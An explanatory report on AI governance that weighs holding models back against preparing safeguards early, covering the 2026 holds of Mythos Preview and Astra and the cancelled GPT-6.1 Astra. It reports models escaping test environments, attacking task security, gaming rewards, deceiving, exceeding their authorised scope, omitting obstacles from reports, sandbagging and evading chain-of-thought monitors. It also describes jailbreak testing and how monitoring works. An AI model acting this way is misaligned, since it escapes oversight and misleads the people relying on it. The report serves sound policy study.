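# Holding back an AI model until safeguards are ready: how far delay can replace preparation

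## What holding a model back means, and the argument that safeguards can wait

In AI governance, a hold is a period in which a developer keeps a trained AI model from general release because its safeguards are not ready. The developer's staff may use the model every day, but ordinary customers cannot. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to release its model Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. In August its competitor OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra for similar reasons. The best-known precedent is OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the staged release was of little use because others could so easily replicate the work.

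The argument that safeguards can wait is that a developer able to hold a model back has little reason to prepare them in advance. It could train the model, find out what it can do, build whatever protections it needs, and release it once they work. Whether this plan is sound depends on which dangers a hold prevents and how long the developer can keep holding the model back.

### From training to general release

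Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The risk of theft begins once the weights are worth stealing, which can happen before training ends because developers save copies along the way. The model's own behaviour becomes a risk at about the same time. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, models often run code and use software tools, so a model can do damage before any employee has used it for work.

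The next stage is internal use, in which employees run the model for research, coding and testing, sometimes with wide access to the company's systems. An employee can use it for private purposes, and the model can take actions that nobody asked for. A company doesn't have to move beyond this stage. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks, and the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else.

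In a restricted release, the developer gives selected outside organisations access. It knows who they are and can cut them off, but it no longer employs the people who use the model or runs all the computers on which the model acts. In a general release, any customer can use the model through a service the developer controls. This is the first stage at which large numbers of strangers can try to misuse it. The developer can still shut down the service, but it cannot take back an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

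Different protections apply at different points in this sequence. Misuse safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse, check who holds an account, and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones. Attackers use jailbreaks to try to get that help anyway. Weight security protects the model's weights from theft, through measures such as encryption and limits on how much data can leave the company's network. When developers use the model internally, they contain it by running it in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and they monitor what it does so that they can interrupt it.

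Misuse safeguards lose most of their value if someone steals a model's weights. In a September 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky pointed out that anyone with the weights could undo the model's refusal training. A stolen copy would also run without the classifiers and account checks, which are on the developer's servers.

### Why a developer might wait

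Most misuse, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, requires access to the model, and holding it back limits access to employees and a few partners. Critics of holds accept this. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected in January 2025 to relying on checks before release, but acknowledged in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that such checks can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a developer's service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post that opposes most delays of public release, also concedes that delay probably lowers the short-term risk from the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse.

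Safeguards are also easier to design when there is a model to test them on. Anthropic had this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023 that matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards. The company defined the early sets in detail but left the later ones largely blank. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had trouble specifying the right safeguards for models several generations away. Testing safeguards in advance is also difficult. Misuse safeguards are usually tested by red-teaming, in which a team tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model and approves the safeguards only if the team fails. A red team can practise on an older model, but that model lacks the ability that causes the worry. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), well-grounded answers about some risks may be out of reach until systems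 that clearly pose them exist. The risks may be significant by then, which counts against waiting.

Some of the work on safeguards depends on the particular model, but a good deal of it does not. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its models resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to develop classifiers, and others then had to build them into the production systems and keep them cheap and fast to run. They also had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get the partners who serve the models on other platforms to run the same checks. Much of this is organisational work that a company can do on an earlier model. OpenAI likewise expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next.

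Waiting can also save money and attention, because a developer that prepares for every threat will build some protections against threats that never appear. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping novices with such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and he was unsure whether the work on preventing jailbreaks had been worth all the effort.

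Simple arithmetic shows how strong this consideration can be. Suppose a safeguard costs C to build, the threat it addresses will appear with probability p, and holding the model back while the developer builds the safeguard late costs a further D. Preparing early costs C whether or not the threat appears, while waiting costs p(C + D) on average, so waiting is cheaper on average whenever D < C(1 − p)/p. If the threat has a one in four chance of appearing, waiting is cheaper as long as the hold costs less than three times as much as the safeguard. This calculation includes only the developer's own costs and assumes that the hold works.

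Finally, release is the developer's own decision. No user can force a company to open a service, and a company that opens one too soon can shut it again. The problem therefore looks unusually forgiving compared with a threat whose timing no one chooses, such as a pandemic, because a developer whose safeguards are late can postpone the release.

### METR's objection

METR replies that a company can endanger the public before releasing a powerful AI model, merely by possessing it or using it in-house. METR contrasts this with products that mainly endanger their buyers, for which testing before release makes sense. Its examples are crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices.

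Thieves may steal a held-back model's weights. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR adds that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use such systems. The model itself may also pursue goals that its makers did not intend. METR suggests it could sabotage further AI research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and that some of this could happen during training. METR compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, which must have strong security long before deployment.

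In another footnote to the same post, METR writes that a developer can end the risk from a public service by closing it, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. But after training stops, the weights still exist and could be stolen as long as security is weak. Holding a model back therefore does not undo its training, a step METR considers much harder to reverse than opening a service.

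METR therefore wants developers to forecast their next models' abilities and avoid building models that their existing protections cannot handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to secure their existing models' weights before training something more powerful. David Janků takes a similar position on regulation in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Janků reasons that a developer would probably not deploy a model it found to be dangerous, but that the model could still spread through theft or accident, as Meta's LLaMA did.

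In January 2025, METR was mostly reasoning about what could happen. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

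The objection refutes the claim about control, because a developer's decision about when to release a model controls only the risks that release creates. It doesn't affect the claim that most misuse needs access, and METR itself calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure".

### If-then commitments

Under the leading companies' policies, delay is the backup if safeguards are not ready in time. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop this approach in 2023, described it in his Carnegie primer as a set of if-then commitments. In their general form, the developer commits to have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the mitigations are late.

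Karnofsky's worked example begins with a tripwire, a capability that triggers the commitment. Here, the capability is advising a malicious person who has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (say, more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the example, a developer should not deploy such a model unless a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, "or even store" it unless terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

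The design keeps one advantage of waiting, since companies don't have to apply the mitigations to models that lack the dangerous capability. It is also meant to make companies start preparing early. A company that estimates when it will reach the tripwire can work backwards to decide when to staff its security and safeguards teams. Karnofsky later listed this as one of his three goals for such policies. He hoped that a company that had publicly tied a capability to a safeguard would try hard to have the safeguard ready. He never counted a substantial voluntary pause among the core goals.

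METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys twelve company policies as of December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, which amounts to a policy of holding back the finished model. Eleven of the twelve policies covered weight security.

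Anthropic has since loosened its commitment. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause in earlier versions of the policy, but replaced that promise in February 2026 with public goals that it grades itself on. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the revision. He argued that a company that slows down alone would mostly encourage its competitors, and that the threat of a forced pause pressured staff to conclude that a model was not dangerous. He had already allowed in 2024 for an escape clause that would release a developer from its commitment if a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model, which makes the fallback weakest when competitors are close behind.

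### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels of dangerous capability to separate dangers that a hold on release can cover from those it cannot. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to such harm.

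In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

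For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment, and misuse safeguards for external deployment. Delaying release can therefore make up only for missing misuse safeguards, because the other two requirements apply whether or not the model is released.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans". The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out these protections and relied on stopping in the meantime. It expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)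 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the framework update as work to come.

### Who defends delay

Karnofsky defended delay as a fallback in 2024, and many others also defend it. During the Astra hold, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "a willingness to slow down" among the company's responsibilities, along with safeguards that keep pace with capability. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the underlying reason in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: safety progress takes time, and developers need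 enough of it at each stage.

No one prominent seems to argue the stronger claim, that a developer can skip preparation because it can always delay. Some people have argued that governments should put off regulation while the science of AI risk is immature, but that argument does not depend on anyone holding a model back.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, comes nearest to a principled case for pausing late. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want AI far beyond human ability, given that without it they will die of ordinary causes. In the simplest model, a successful launch raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so an immediate launch is worth it as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety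 work advances, which gives waiting some value. An early launch is favoured if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon drops, or very slow, because waiting gains little. The longest delays make sense when progress is between these extremes. For many of the model's settings, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

This has the same structure as the argument for waiting, which is to get the model first and then take the time. It gives that argument only limited support, because Bostrom is writing about superintelligence and the survival of people now living, which have little to do with classifiers or account checks. The simple models also assume that all the danger comes from a single launch, an assumption METR rejects. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

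### How long a hold must last

Whether delay can replace preparation is partly a question of arithmetic. Let L be a safeguard's lead time, the months from the start of work until the safeguard is good enough to rely on. Let a be the head start, the months by which that work began before the dangerous capability appeared. The hold that the developer needs is then

H = max(0, L − a).

The zero applies to a developer who started early enough to need no hold. Let W be the usable window, which is how long a hold can last before theft, an equivalent model elsewhere or pressure to release ends its benefit. Delay can replace preparation only if H is no longer than W and the risk to people during those H months is acceptable.

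Take invented numbers: a safeguard with a lead time of 12 months and a usable window of 6.

| Situation | L | a | H | Does H fit a window of 6 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 12 | 0 | 12 | No, the safeguard comes 6 months too late |
| No preparation, but the finished model speeds up the work | 9 | 0 | 9 | No, it comes 3 months too late |
| Work began 6 months early | 12 | 6 | 6 | Just |
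| Work began 8 months early | 12 | 8 | 4 | Yes, with 2 months to spare |

If a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the developer can hold the model back for only six, the developer has to do the other six months of work before the hold begins, or shorten the work. Safeguards may well be easier to build once the model exists, but in this example access to the finished model would have to halve the lead time before the developer could safely wait until then to start. If a release depends on several safeguards and teams build them in parallel, the hold has to last until the slowest one is ready.

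Developers do not know W in advance. It depends on how skilled thieves are, how patient investors are and how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Suppose every length from 3 to 12 months is equally likely. A 4-month hold would then fit within the window in eight cases out of nine, a 9-month hold in one out of three, and a 12-month hold almost never. An early start on safeguards is therefore useful even to a developer who expects a long window.

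A hold can fit the window and still be too risky, so the risk during the hold has to be assessed separately. If a model in internal use has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing serious harm (another invented figure), the chance is about 4 per cent over a 4-month hold and about 11 per cent over 12 months. Monitoring and containment lower the monthly risk, but only if they are ready when internal use begins.

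Weight security gains the least from a delayed release, because capable weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. The window is close to zero, so the condition becomes a ≥ L, meaning the security work must be complete when the capability appears. A developer who is going to miss that date has to postpone training. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, to allow for more security. The lead time for protection against the most capable thieves may be longer than any company would wait. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that within two years the company would reach capabilities that call for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in time, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by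 adopting security so strict that it would slow the company down almost as much.

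## How the holds of 2026 went at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic kept abilities like those of Mythos Preview from the public for about two months after announcing the model. OpenAI slowed its model Astra for about four weeks, and later cancelled the release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies had already started work on safeguards when the danger appeared, so these three holds mostly show how long a hold lasts when much of that work is already done.

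### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to Project Glasswing. This group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure used the model to secure important software. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

Anthropic released the model generally on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, under the name Claude Fable 5. Its staff had been using Mythos Preview since before the announcement, apparently from 24 February, which would make the hold 105 days. The 63-day figure is firmer because Anthropic did not say in its launch post for Fable 5 when internal use began. The US government later forced the company to withdraw the model temporarily.

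Fable 5, the model the public got, is a successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April. Anthropic launched Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and moved the Glasswing members to Mythos 5. It described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The 63 days therefore measure how long Anthropic withheld a level of ability from the public.

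Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier broad because models of this class can carry out several stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. It added the distillation classifier after finding large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models, whose makers could release them without safeguards.

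Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless, and staff can spot the pattern only if they still have the earlier requests. The company promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it.

Before the launch, outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. None produced a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly any dangerous request. The outside red teams Anthropic hired did not find one for long tasks either. The most concerning result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

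Other tests challenged the safeguards less. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In Anthropic's own hacking evaluations, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It wants finding them to take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. That standard suits most cybercrime, where the damage grows with the number of attacks, much better than it suits biological weapons, where a single success could be a catastrophe.

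#### A head start, and its limits

Anthropic could finish in about two months partly because it had started long before. It described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its previous work, with extra coverage. It had also switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. If internal use of Mythos Preview began in late February 2026, the head start a, counted from those safeguards, was at least 9 months. The hold H was about 3.5 months, so the lead time L = a + H was at least 12.5 months. A company that needed all the same steps but began them in February 2026 would have been ready in about March 2027.

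This estimate is rough, because some of the earlier work may have been unnecessary and a capable model might have sped up the rest. The head start was also shorter for cybersecurity than for biology. Opus 4.6, one of the older models that Anthropic compared with Fable 5, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. For hacking, the company could probably reuse infrastructure, such as its production systems and complaint handling, more than any long experience of telling good requests from bad ones.

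Anthropic also saved time by accepting false alarms. In effect, a classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. A low cut-off blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. With further work, the classifier can catch the same attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. A developer in a hurry can set the cut-off low and do that work after release. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that it planned to narrow them afterwards.

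On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Attacks are probably much rarer than that, so most flagged sessions were probably harmless. If, for illustration, one session in 1,000 were an attack and the classifiers flagged 50, including that one, the other 49 would come from people who meant no harm. The rate also depends on the user's work. Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would set off the classifiers constantly, while a lawyer drafting contracts might never do so.

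Biology fared worst, even though Anthropic had worked on it the longest. Its older classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and by June it was no longer sure that this was enough. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell in unpublished variants from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

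Anthropic had a long head start in biology, but it had used that time to prepare for a different threat. A filter for a few weapons questions doesn't help much in telling a gene-therapy researcher from someone with bad intentions who asks about the same virus. Anthropic learned how serious the problem was by testing the new models, which supports the view that some safeguards can't be prepared before the model exists. But the company blocked most of biology and released the models' other capabilities, rather than extending the hold until it had a precise filter.

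Anthropic planned restricted releases for those it had shut out. A small number of life scientists would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, and security organisations could apply for Mythos 5. In effect, the hold on the most dangerous abilities continued after 9 June. The general public got the model's coding, office and analytical skills, but still had Opus 4.8 for hacking and most of biology.

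### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model for two reasons. The first was that other OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. The second reason was Astra's own test results, which showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

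OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September describe several pauses, with different causes and lengths.

| What OpenAI paused | Cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face hack | A more limited way to run code returned fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the remaining work case by case |
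| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Hugging Face hack | Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls after two weeks |
| A large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra | The training environment did not yet meet new safety and security standards | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security controls | Possible Critical capability | Work resumed as it met the controls, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |

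Most of these pauses affected research and training. Together they amount to a slowdown rather than a full halt, since OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale throughout. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development, and it responded by specifying new controls within days and pausing whatever didn't comply. It restarted the large run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting at that point. Only OpenAI could decide whether all this satisfied the framework.

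#### What OpenAI added

OpenAI required stronger isolation in its research environments for any program that runs code written by a model. It also arranged the network so that breaking into one part would not by itself give access to the internet. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra and limited who could access them.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It had previously concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, leaving some training and testing with tools unmonitored. Under the new rules it monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model before Astra. From 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes each token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators.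 These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

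Against misuse, OpenAI had more to build on. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. For Astra it concentrated on refusal training. On a set of jailbreak attempts in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but it isn't enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

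1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83.

Real attempts are not independent, and a user of the released model also has to get past classifiers and OpenAI's checks on past conversations. The company made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. The comparison with older models also needs care. In a related set of tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompts came from attacker models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to score badly. OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker kept out of Astra's training, to see whether Astra's resistance carried over to new attacks.

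OpenAI also had to protect against Astra itself. It modelled a test on a famous recent failure, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and including a tempting way to cheat by attacking the security systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 per cent of the tests that instructed it to develop exploits, and Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gave figures of 48 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra on what appears to be the same evaluation. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra's result is good news, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

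#### The Critical rating and the release

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

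OpenAI had imposed its controls 25 days before this rating, when it had not confirmed the capability but could not rule it out. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent most of August under the old rules.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, starting with a limited set of organisations and adding paying ChatGPT users and developers over the next days. Like Anthropic, it kept back the strongest hacking functions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but most users were blocked from using it to write exploits. A small group of testers had fuller access, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber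 tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. The monitor for misbehaviour could interrupt work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model continued, and for developers using the model through their own software, the task would stop.

Much of the new monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, and this safeguard was weaker for Astra at the end of the hold than it had been for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and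 it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that these were mostly tests in which people had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. The four-week hold was long enough to extend the monitoring to more of the company's work, but evidently not to make Astra's reasoning easier to monitor, and OpenAI released the model with that problem unsolved.

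### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

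Here a user could make an innocent request and get an unrequested action or a misleading report, so a classifier that looks for dangerous requests wouldn't help. Monitoring can catch some of this behaviour, but OpenAI regards it as a second line of defence and wants the model itself to behave well. The obvious remedy is more or different training, which may produce what is in practice another model. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also protected only OpenAI's customers, though Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe for internal use as well.

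OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether staff kept using it or how much of it went into the next version. OpenAI still released two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, in the same period. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether Terra respects warnings, cheats on hard hacking tasks or deceives users. The tests cover problems close to those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

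GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, a level none of its earlier releases had reached. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the model's system card, OpenAI's published account of its tests and safeguards. On most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

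The omitted obstacles sound like a milder form of the reporting problem in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presumably found the difference large enough to release one model and cancel the other, but outsiders have no common scale for comparing them. Mowshowitz draws a gloomier conclusion from the similar alignment scores. He argues that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes the tests more misleading, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score is probably less aligned. This is plausible, although it is hard to say how much less aligned. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering results, as Mowshowitz also says.

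An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that some faults can be repaired quickly. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, got access on 26 October, three weeks before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions with different safeguards switched off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, which earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the fault if nobody had noticed it.

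That took a week, whereas OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. One possible reason is that training a model to refuse a well-defined kind of request is easier than removing a tendency to mislead, which can show up in almost any task. Another is that OpenAI had a better model on the way and saw no point in repairing the old one. The successor was only 50 days off, so cancelling hurt OpenAI much less than it would hurt a company that releases one model a year.

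Outside testers also have to evaluate models that are still changing. People who tried GPT-6.2 early complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. If a model changes that close to release, a safety test from a few weeks earlier may not describe the version customers get.

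### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check the release dates and which requests the released models refuse. The reasons for the holds are known almost entirely from the companies' own statements. Anthropic attributed the wait for Fable 5 to safeguards, and there is no reason to doubt that they mattered. But it also priced the model at less than half the rate of Mythos Preview, and it expected to be so short of computing capacity that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks. Some of the 63 days may have gone into making the model affordable to run, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown.

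The decision to slow down is just as hard to check. Axios noted that OpenAI announced its pauses a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Anthropic may have been better prepared, or it may have been less cautious. Each company was judging its own safeguards, largely on evidence that only it had. The public learned of the GPT-6.1 cancellation from a newspaper, and other holds, or decisions not to hold, may have gone unreported.

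The three cases also don't show how much harm the holds prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. They do prove that a company can hold back a valuable model for one to three months while competitors are active, and then release most of its abilities.

None of the three cases is a clear example of a developer that did no preparation. The closest is OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of its own research, the part of its work that was least ready in August. OpenAI could build its misuse safeguards on six months of earlier launches and finish them while it held Astra back. It had no such head start on securing its research environments against its own models, and had to stop training runs and rebuild systems already in use, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

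## Theft of the model while it is held

Holding a model back from customers doesn't protect its weights from theft, or the earlier copies that developers save during training. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model had started to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such copies let a developer undo a mistake, but a thief could also steal one before the model is finished.

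Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American think tank RAND (2024), lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. One is computing power, which for the models of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

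A theft resembles an open-weight release in that the copy runs without the developer's misuse safeguards and the developer cannot recall or repair it. But a theft would probably be less visible, because a criminal group or spy agency may keep the copy to itself, and the public might never learn that it exists. Such a group also doesn't have the worries about reputation and lawsuits that a company publishing weights has.

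### What an unprotected copy can do

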